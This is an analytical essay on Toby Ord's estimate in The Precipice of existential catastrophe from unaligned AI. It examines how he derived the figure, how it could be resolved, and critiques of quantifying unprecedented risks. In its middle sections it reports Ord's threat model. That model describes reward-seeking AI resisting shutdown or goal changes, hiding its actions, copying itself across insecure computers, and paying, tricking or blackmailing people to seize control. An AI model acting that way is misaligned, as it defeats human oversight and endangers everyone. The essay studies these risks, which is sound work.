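# Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from AI, and whether it can be scored

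## What Ord estimated and how he reached the number

*The Precipice* (2020) is a book about threats to humanity's long-term future by Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord goes through the threats one by one, from asteroids to engineered diseases, and in the sixth chapter he gives each a probability. The highest is one in ten, for the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

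Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a bad future that nobody could escape would also count. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Ord labels one row of his table "Unaligned AI". The label mainly covers systems that take control of the future in pursuit of goals that are not ours, though readers dispute how much else it covers. Such systems would be examples of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that outperforms humans at almost every task.

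The "one in ten" is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, not a measured frequency. There is no record of earlier civilisations that built AGI, so nobody can count how many suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord says in the book that he means the credence humanity ought to have, given the best evidence it has now.

### Table 6.1

Ord collected his estimates in a single table, which he discussed in a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published in March 2020 as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord was a trustee of their employer, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, so the interview was friendly. Robert Wiblin read out most of the table's rows on air. The rest appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post signed MichaelA.

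| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks (nanotechnology, lasting dystopia and so on) | 1 in 50 |
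| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total, and Ord rates it a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The rows add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is nearer 18%. Ord's "one in six" (16.7%) is about as close to that as such round numbers allow.

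The estimates rise steeply from the top of the table to the bottom because humanity's long survival is evidence that natural risks are low, but not that a technology that does not exist yet is safe. Humanity has lived through some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, and a species that faced even a 1% risk of extinction in each century would almost certainly not have lasted that long. Arden Koehler, the second interviewer, asked Ord whether his figures rose with the novelty of the threat. He agreed that there was a strong connection, because there are more data to confirm a low rate for dangers with more precedent.

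### Fifty per cent times twenty per cent

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord split the AI figure into two parts. One is the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the period. The other is the chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. He put the first at about 50% and the second at about 20%:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI surpasses humanity) × P(humanity loses its potential, given such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

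The sum leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause, and so treats that chance as small enough to ignore.

For the 50%, Ord writes that he starts from the overall view of the expert community, which he takes to be that AGI has something like a one-in-two chance of arriving in the coming century. The evidence he describes at most length is a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. It asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

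This support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers' answers clearly depended a good deal on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a second version, which asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are close to logically equivalent, yet the average forecast for the second reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138. Ord's hundred years end around 2120. Answers to the first version imply that the chance of AGI by then is above one half, while answers to the second imply that it is below. Ord's 50% falls between the two, which is reasonable. The forecasts also depended on who was answering. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North America.

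Ord warns in the book that the survey measures what experts find plausible more than when AGI will actually come, and he notes how much they disagreed. He concludes from it only that experts on the whole do not regard AGI as an impossible dream. In the interview, Ord, whose first degree was in computer science, added that his own knowledge of the field supported a similar figure, and that surveys of the public also give about 50%, though he didn't name any. The public's figure is weak evidence, since one would expect people who have no idea to say roughly one half too. Ord claimed that anyone who proposed a "wildly different number" would have to defend it.

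Ord bases the 20% more on argument than on surveys. In the book, he starts by observing that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their mental abilities. If humans build AGI, they give up that advantage. They might still keep control by making systems that always obey or whose goals match human ones, but Ord reports that the few researchers working on such plans have found them much harder than expected.

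He explains why using the methods that looked most promising when he was writing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in whatever way brings it the most reward, and its designers have to decide what earns reward. Human values are too complicated to write down, and nobody knows how to infer them fully from people's behavior. So any near-term attempt to give a system human values would produce a flawed copy, with important parts missing. That might do little harm in a weak system, but a highly capable one would have reasons to resist correction, because being shut down or having its goals changed would reduce the reward it could expect. It would also have reasons to gather resources and to hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it.

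Ord does not think an AI system would need robots to take control of the world. He sketches a route in which the system copies itself across thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, and pays, tricks or blackmails people into doing its physical work. Criminals have already done each of these things. He concedes that the last step, from something like a large criminal network to control over the world, is more speculative, and he calls the whole case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in the book.

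Ord thought that clear evidence of danger would deter AI developers less than it might seem. Koehler had put to him a version of the objection that nobody would switch on a system they knew to be so dangerous. Ord answered that states built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do. He added that the evidence about AI will probably stay ambiguous, so some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who think it is small will go ahead.

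These arguments give a reason to take the second factor seriously, but the specific figure of 20% is Ord's judgement. He asked Wiblin and colleagues why anyone would put the chance of coming through safely much above 80% when the people working on the problem were not hopeful. Later in the interview he said he saw a reasonable chance of humans no longer being in control, "somewhere between 5% and 95%". With the first factor fixed at one half, that range would allow a final estimate anywhere from 2.5% to 47.5%.

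This judgement also differs from the survey's result. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents how human-level AI would turn out for humanity in the long run, and the median researcher gave a 5% probability to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Ord found that remarkable, and asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would say such a thing about the field's ultimate goal. But 5% is a quarter of Ord's own 20%, and using it instead would lower his estimate from one in ten to one in forty. The comparison is rough, because "extremely bad" and "existential catastrophe" need not cover the same futures. Still, Ord relied on machine-learning researchers in general for whether AGI would arrive, but gave more weight to alignment researchers, the much smaller group who try to make AI systems share or respect human goals, on whether it would go well.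 One reason to do so is that they know the problem best, but people who were already worried are more likely to take up that work, which counts against giving their views more weight.

*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people later wrote for an exercise in criticising influential texts, similarly describes the figures in Ord's table as plausibility judgements informed by intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion. That seems right, and Ord's account does not contradict it.

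### What he attached to the figure

In the caption to his table, Ord asks readers to treat the estimates as giving the right order of magnitude, and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, though it is hard to say what it means for a credence to be too high or too low by some factor.

Ord also played down his disagreement with moderate sceptics. He said in the interview that an estimate of 2% for the risk from AI this century would not be "all that different" from his own, because with so little evidence and so much judgement involved, it would not take much to shift someone's estimate by a factor of five. Nor would the difference change much about what to do. In the book he says the same of a reader who puts the risk at one in a hundred. So a critic who arrives at 2% has not refuted Ord by Ord's own standard, and his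 estimate is much less precise than "one in ten" sounds.

Ord's figures are his best guesses after allowing for the likelihood that humanity will notice the danger and respond. For all risks together, he put the "business as usual" figure, which assumes everyone carries on as before, at about one in three, twice his headline figure of one in six. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before anyone pulls the trigger.

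Koehler asked Ord why he expected that. Ord answered that as AI and biotechnology mature, there will be signs of their power that nobody can ignore, and probably some near misses, and that these will alert people to the risk if the arguments have not already done so. He wondered whether the headline figure should be one in three, since that comes closer to showing how much there is to gain from acting. He kept one in six because people normally take a probability to be a best guess at what will happen, and because "business as usual", the assumption behind one in three, is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays at its present level or that it keeps growing at its present rate.

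The one-in-three figure covers every risk in the table, and Ord did not split it by source in the interview. But when he explained the response he expected, he named AI and engineered pandemics as the two risks he had in mind. His one-in-ten estimate for AI therefore presumably includes a sizeable discount for precautions that nobody had yet taken in 2020, which makes it partly a forecast of how people will behave once they are frightened of AI.

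### Why he gave numbers, and who had done so before

Ord gave numbers despite his many caveats. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. If he just called a risk serious, readers could not tell whether he meant something far larger or one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, which still justifies wearing a seat belt. In the book he points out that some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in fifty. The phrase's meaning also depends on the stakes, because it tends to suggest that a risk is small enough to set aside, and a one-in-fifty chance of losing everything is not.

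Ord said he had tried to keep his own estimates separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. He did not expect a reader who followed his few pages on a given risk to feel compelled to accept his probability for it, but he supposed that readers would want to know what he thought. It is not obvious whether sharing such estimates does more good than harm. *A critique of The Precipice* reports disagreement among its four authors over whether unreliable numbers are better than none or only create false confidence.

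Few of the figures other people had published resembled Ord's. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. Tickell, reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought this too gloomy and said he had more faith in human ingenuity. Rees counted super-intelligent robots among the dangers, according to The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, but his odds cover all the dangers at once. A civilisation can also collapse without destroying humanity's whole future, so Rees's one in two and Ord's one in six are estimates of different events.

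The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. It used this figure to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future people and did not present it as a finding about any particular threat.

The closest forerunner is a poll taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 2% from engineered pandemics and 19% from any cause. AI was unusual in that the median was also 5% for a disaster that killed a billion people, which suggests participants thought an AI disaster on that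 scale would probably kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median fell from 5% for a billion deaths to 0.05% for extinction.

The poll's overall figure is close to Ord's one in six and its AI figure is half of his, although the poll covered only extinction and a slightly shorter period. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have stood for zero, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe are not a random sample.

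Nick Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the danger from AI before Ord's. It gives scenarios and arguments rather than odds. To gather expert opinion, Bostrom again used a poll, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, he and Müller asked four groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence might arrive and what risks they saw in it. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

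The specialist literature did contain numerical estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. But it was rare for one author to set out his own probabilities for the whole range of risks, including AI, in a book for the general public. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum user asking for better sources admitted that the best support they could offer for a personal figure of 10% was the informal poll from 2008. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive as Ord's table, but also warned that people might anchor too strongly on Ord's estimates.

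## What would count as the catastrophe

To score a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event happened, using criteria fixed in advance. Forecasters call this resolving the question. A question about an election can usually be resolved within days. To resolve Ord's estimate, a judge would have to decide whether an existential catastrophe had happened, whether it fell within the hundred years, and whether unaligned AI caused it.

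### Loss of potential, not death

Ord defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, so an event can qualify without killing anyone. He was not thinking mainly of extinction when he talked about AI, and he told Wiblin and colleagues in March 2020, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He doubted that even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, because humans are the most interesting thing it would have access to. It might instead keep people alive and use them to pursue its own goal. Ord would still call that an existential catastrophe, because people would have lost almost all say over their future.

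Yet in their introduction to that same interview, Wiblin and colleagues listed among its topics "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction in the next century". Substituting extinction for existential catastrophe is an easy mistake, and a common one. In *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a user on the forum LessWrong asked why Ord put the chance that humanity would "die this century due to AI risk" at only one in ten. An article about his total for all risks is headlined *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* but uses "existential catastrophe" in the text. Hadshar compared Ord's figures with those from a forecasting tournament and put his 10% in the rows for extinction, though with a footnote warning that his definition is broader and his period longer. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, deliberately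 treats the two terms as interchangeable because it covers only the existential risks that relate to extinction.

Some coverage reports Ord's estimates correctly, at least in part. The headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) states both the event and the period correctly. An AI-generated abstract of the interview by Wiblin and colleagues wrongly gives the one in six as a chance of extinction, but correctly gives the 10% for AI as a chance that humans lose control.

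The same confusion affects other people's figures. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios listed several well-known people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. It noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

The difference matters because extinction is only part of what Ord's 10% covers. He did not say in the interview how large a part, so a reader can infer only that his probability of extinction from AI is no higher than 10%. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), published five years before the book, advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever that term would do, because everyone understands it.

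Ord also says he leaves the thresholds vague, including how much of its potential humanity would have to lose. A permanent collapse can count even if "some remote chance of recovery" remains, but the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Michael Aird, reproduces this passage from Ord's book.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, worked out what a more exact version might look like. On the definition she leans towards, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

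E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here V is the value of the future, and E[V] is its expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. E_C[V] is the expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. To count as an existential catastrophe, C must destroy more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. An AI takeover that destroyed 70% of what extinction would destroy would count as an existential catastrophe if α were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

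*Existential Change*, a book chapter, dismisses existential risk as "too vague and arbitrary a concept" and argues that definitions like Ord's depend either on an author's own vision of a high-tech utopia or on a fuzzy idea of "our potential". That seems too strong as a general verdict, since people can recognise the clear cases even if the boundary is vague. But the vagueness is a serious problem for Ord's AI estimate, because the outcome he described to Wiblin, in which people are alive but under an AI's control, is much closer to the boundary than extinction is.

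### When the hundred years end

Ord's period runs to about 2120, though in the interview he often said "this century". The difference is small. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over a hundred years would mean about an 8% chance over the eighty years to 2100 (1 − 0.9^0.8 ≈ 0.081). A judge still needs an end date, because an AI takeover in 2110 would fall within Ord's period but too late for the many forecasts that stop at 2100.

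A catastrophe counts if its point of no return comes by 2120, even if the harm comes later. Ord explains this in another passage that Convergence Analysis reproduced. He was thinking of climate change, but the rule applies equally to AI. If a system gained irreversible control in 2115 and did no visible damage until 2150, the catastrophe would count as happening in 2115.

Humanity's extinction can also come from something other than the original cause of the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They date the existential catastrophe to the start of the regime, because from then on extinction was only a matter of time.

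The point of no return may also pass unnoticed. Greaves describes a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it, which is rational given what they know. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, even if people only learn later that it is permanent. A judge outside the inner circle in 2120 could therefore reason well from the available evidence and still wrongly rule that there had been no existential catastrophe.

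An existential catastrophe can happen without life getting worse. Ord writes that if humanity could do far better than it does now, anything that froze the world in its present state would count as one. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but loses most of what its life could have been.

### What "unaligned AI" covers

Aird could find no precise definition of "unaligned AI" in the book. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he listed five things that the label might include:

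- systems that do not even try to follow their operators' instructions or values, such as an AI that schemes to seize power
- systems that do try, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that serve their operators successfully but not the rest of humanity, such as the obedient AI of a power-hungry ruler
- systems that faithfully serve the values people believe they have, but not the ones they really have, or would have after reflection
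- systems that pursue no goals of their own but do damage as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord's main concern is AI systems that seize power. He also says that an AI's builders may care more about winning wars or making profits than about human values, and he mentions "other threats", including deliberate misuse and a "slow slide" in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems. Aird could not tell whether the 10% included these other risks, and set out three readings. On reading A, the 10% covers all of the risks Ord lists. On readings B and C, it covers only some of them. The rest add negligible risk on reading B, and a real risk that Ord did not estimate on reading C.

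Reading B is hard to believe, as Aird's own comment suggests. Ord included a one-in-a-billion risk in his table, so a risk too small for him to mention would have to be tiny. If C is right, the total risk from AI is higher than one in ten. Aird tentatively thought each of the first four items could contribute substantially, and said B or C might give him reason to worry more than a 10% risk would.

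Ord's remarks to Wiblin and colleagues fit reading C best. The second factor in his calculation was the chance that humanity loses control of its future to AI. A tyrant with an obedient AI doesn't fit that description very well, and Ord's table has another row that includes lasting dystopias. He also said he would be much less worried about an AI that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. That suggests the side effects of goalless systems make up little of the 10%. The slow slide is a way of losing control to AI, so it probably counts toward the 10%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Ord was giving an overview rather than defining the catastrophe.

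### Four cases for a judge in 2120

Suppose a small group asks an AI system to design a lethal virus and releases it, and only 3,000 people survive. The survivors might not be able to say which of Ord's risks this was. He gives engineered pandemics their own row, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the row includes weapons programmes and cults that want to kill everyone. He said such diseases are so dangerous because someone is aiming at destruction. In this case that was the group, and the AI only designed the virus, which points to the pandemic row. But Aird's list includes misuse, so reading A puts the case under AI, and Hadshar reports that forecasters named bioweapons as one of the ways AI might cause extinction.

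If the AI had tricked the group into releasing the virus to serve the AI's own purposes, the catastrophe would count as one from AI under any interpretation. To find out whether it had, investigators would need the laboratory's records and the system's logs, and 3,000 survivors might not be able to recover either. If the virus had killed everyone, an existential catastrophe would certainly have occurred, but nobody would be left to classify it.

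Suppose there is no attack. Companies, armies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and better, until people could not take control back if they tried. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls risks that build up like this "accumulative", as opposed to risks from a single decisive event. Historians and political scientists could try to judge whether people had lost control. Their best evidence would be cases in which people had tried to overrule an important system or switch it off. A recent success would suggest that people were still in control. But if nobody had tried, there would be little to go on, because a society that never wants to overrule its AI looks much like one that can't. The loss of control would also be hard to date, since no particular handover need have made it irreversible. Scholars might therefore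 be unable to tell whether it happened in 2118, inside Ord's period, or in 2125, outside it.

A different problem arises if AI systems control the world permanently and everyone is comfortable. People might agree that AI was in charge, and surveys could show that they were happy, but the judge would still need to decide whether this was good enough. Ord said in the interview that humanity comes through safely if it keeps control or makes sure that the AI systems build a future that is "excellent, surpassingly good by our own perspective". A merely pleasant future would not meet that standard. People's contentment would not be enough either, because Ord's examples of dystopia include ones that people want, such as a world in which they deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

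But AI control is not automatically a catastrophe. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports Ord as saying that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. Greaves argues that AI could replace humans entirely without catastrophe if it was intelligent and sentient, or went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. A judge would therefore need to know whether the AI systems had experiences, and how good a future humanity could otherwise have had. Philosophers could argue about both questions in 2120, but surveys and economic statistics would not answer them.

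In the last case, AI systems wreck the world's infrastructure in 2095 and most people die, but several million survive and the collapse might still be reversible. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe only if it is global and irreversible. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that by collapse he means a world with no civilisation anywhere, as it was 15,000 years ago. A return to pre-industrial life would not count. Such a collapse becomes an existential catastrophe if the survivors are more likely to die out than to rebuild civilisation.

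By 2120 the survivors of a collapse could count their numbers and see whether anyone still farmed or could read. But to decide whether the collapse was an existential catastrophe, they would have to forecast the next few thousand years. Ord reported that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at about 10%. He was fairly hopeful because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, though Wiblin pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution. Ord's test in the interview seems looser than the wording in his book. If the survivors had a 40% chance of rebuilding, the collapse would seem to count under the interview's test, because they would be more likely to die out than to recover, but not under the book's, because 40% is much more than a "remote chance".

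If the survivors' descendants had rebuilt civilisation by 2400, the ruling could seem wrong, because the loss would not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a similar case, in which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping a world regime, and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On that definition, the collapse would remain an existential catastrophe even if humanity recovered. The recovery would be a separate and equally dramatic gain, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe". A judge could then rule in 2120 without waiting for 2400, but would need an agreed probability of recovery, and the estimates Ord reported differ widely.

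### Criteria that people can count

Forecasting researchers usually avoid these problems by asking how many people would die or survive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar, its organisers defined an AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and an AI extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The latest date they asked about was 2100.

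| Case | More than 10% die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 left | Ord's event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed virus, 3,000 survivors | Yes | Yes | Probably, but perhaps under engineered pandemics |
| Gradual handover of power | No | No | Yes, if it is irreversible and most of the future's value is lost |
| Comfortable world under permanent AI control | No | No | Depends on how good the future could have been |
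| Collapse in 2095, several million survivors | Yes | No | Depends on the chance of recovery |

The 10% threshold counts disasters from which the survivors rebuild, which Ord excludes. It also misses any loss of control in which few people die, and any population decline that takes longer than five years. The 5,000 threshold would rarely count a disaster that Ord would exclude, since humanity might well never recover from so small a number. But it misses every future in which an AI keeps a large population alive, which is the kind of future Ord described when he said he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk.

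A death count does not establish the cause either. The XPT question was whether *AI* would cause the deaths, so its judges would have the same trouble as Ord's in deciding whether the AI-designed virus counts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to explore why they disagreed. The researchers wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. They settled for extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, which they defined as annual world output below $1 trillion, or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years. These thresholds are exact, but nobody in 2120 could check whether a collapse would last that long.

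The researchers also asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. This question covers the gradual handover, which the death counts miss, but also futures that people might welcome, such as one in which they freely choose to follow AI systems' advice. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

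None of these questions can substitute for Ord's. A forecaster could give a 1% chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people and still agree with Ord's one in ten, if they expected most existential catastrophes from AI to leave far more people alive.

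## Whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything

An existential catastrophe from AI would happen once or not at all. Even if everyone agreed on what would count as one, neither outcome would show whether the right figure in 2020 was one in ten or one in twenty. Some critics conclude that the figure is meaningless. Others accept that it means something but think that nobody knows enough to give it, or that quoting it in public does harm. Answering one of these objections often does not answer the others.

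### Frequency, chance and credence

The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency, the share of cases in a long series in which something happens. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, gives the standard example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by making 100 draws, of which about 40 should be white. There are no earlier civilisations with AGI to count, so Ord's "one in ten" has no meaning as a frequency.

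A probability can also be a physical chance, which exists whether or not anyone knows it. A radium atom, for example, has a definite chance of decaying in the next year. *Making Sense of P(doom)* (2025), a short online note, treats the chance of doom from AI as the share of quantum timelines in which it happens, and grants that nobody can find out what that share is. On this reading, "one in ten" is meaningful but could be badly wrong, because the real chance in 2020 might have been 0.1% or 60%. It might even have been 0 or 1, if the laws of nature had already settled the outcome. People who say "one in ten" do not usually mean to take a position on whether the outcome was already settled.

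Ord's one in ten is a credence, or degree of belief. Someone who holds it thinks the catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn that also holds nine white ones. The comparison makes sense even though only draws from the urn have a frequency. Credences also have to be consistent with one another. A person who gives 10% to an existential catastrophe from AI must give 90% to no such catastrophe, and cannot give 15% to extinction from AI, since extinction is one form of existential catastrophe.

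These rules forbid contradictions, but a credence of one in a million would satisfy them as well as one in ten does. In the comments under *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a reader argued that it is basically meaningless to ask whether Ord's figures are accurate, because there are too few events to check them against. Aird replied that a project like Ord's is most useful if it aims at the credence the evidence supports, and that people can then criticise an estimate as more or less reasonable. Ord's position depends on Aird being right, because Ord says his estimate is the credence humanity *ought* to have. The harder question is whether the evidence about AI supports any number, even roughly.

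### Which past cases to count

Probability estimates are usually based on past cases. To estimate a driver's risk of an accident, an insurer looks at the records of similar drivers, such as those of the same age in the same city. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. But every event belongs to many reference classes, the frequency of the outcome can differ greatly between them, and the records do not show which class to use.

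Machines more intelligent than people would be a new technology. None of the thousands of technologies that people have invented has destroyed humanity's potential, which suggests a risk close to zero. But humans would also be a species sharing the planet with something more intelligent, which is the comparison Ord draws. Chimpanzees and blackbirds are already in that position and do not control their own futures, which suggests a risk close to one. Alexander starts with a low estimate because of the record of past technologies, but adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting technologies is not enough.

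Counting the years without human extinction does not avoid the problem, because a surviving species will always count zero extinctions of its own, however high the risk was. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, people cannot witness the destruction of humanity's potential before it happens. This weakens the argument in *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the EA Forum, that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero.

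Ord also showed that estimating risk from humanity's survival depends heavily on where the count begins. Counting all of humanity's 2,000 centuries suggests a risk below one in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning gives 2% when counting only the 50 or so centuries with cities and writing, and 50% when counting only the two or so with industry. He was explaining why humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the danger of civilisation collapsing. It is even weaker evidence about the danger from AGI, which does not exist yet.

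The reference-class problem is a matter of degree, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) acknowledge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An estimate of car accidents might change by 20% depending on which records are used, which insurers can tolerate. Political forecasts are less secure. In 2015 a forecaster could have classed a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Past cases may still count against extreme estimates. The record of other technologies makes 90% hard to defend, and the comparison with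 other species does the same for one in a million, but that leaves a wide range in between.

### The case against using the number

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case against relying on estimates like Ord's. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on controversial beliefs which reasonable people can reject. An example of such a limit would be a ban on releasing AI models openly.
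2. If the justification depends on a probability, somebody must be able to defend that probability to a sceptic. There are only three known ways to do so: count past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or point to the forecaster's record.
3. There are no past cases similar enough to count.
4. There is no accepted theory from which to derive the figure.
5. No forecaster has shown skill at questions of this kind.
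6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the fourth step by comparing AI with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming it would match the human brain, but that assumption is doubtful, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

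For the fifth step, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't indicate skill at forecasting alien landings. They also argue from the arithmetic of scoring that even a very long record would not reveal a habit of overstating rare dangers.

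The spread of existing estimates supports the skeptics' case. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12% for extinction from AI by 2100, after months of trying to persuade each other. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such disagreement to a room of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would make one doubt their expertise. The comparison is a little unfair, because cardiologists have thousands of past patients to learn from and so ought to agree. Without such a record, honest and competent people may well disagree this much, but knowing that they are honest doesn't help a reader choose between their figures.

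The argument is strongest against Ord's 20% estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of its future if it builds AGI. He had reasons to expect trouble from systems that maximise reward, but no theory for why they implied 20% rather than 2%. He more or less conceded this when he said that readers need not feel compelled to accept his figures.

The first premise is more open to dispute, because it puts the whole burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say so openly, and they leave aside the reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk. But a government that decides against restrictions is also relying on a view of how large the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event. They also mention that Lina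 Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies something like 0.015%. Their remark is rough and isn't a forecast, but it conveys their disagreement with Khan better than the word "optimist" could.

They advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* similarly argues that if a bill would halve the odds of a disaster, a politician who wants to halve them does not need to know what they were before. This works well for cheap measures, but whether halving the risk is worth the price of an expensive one depends on whether the risk starts at 10% or at 0.01%.

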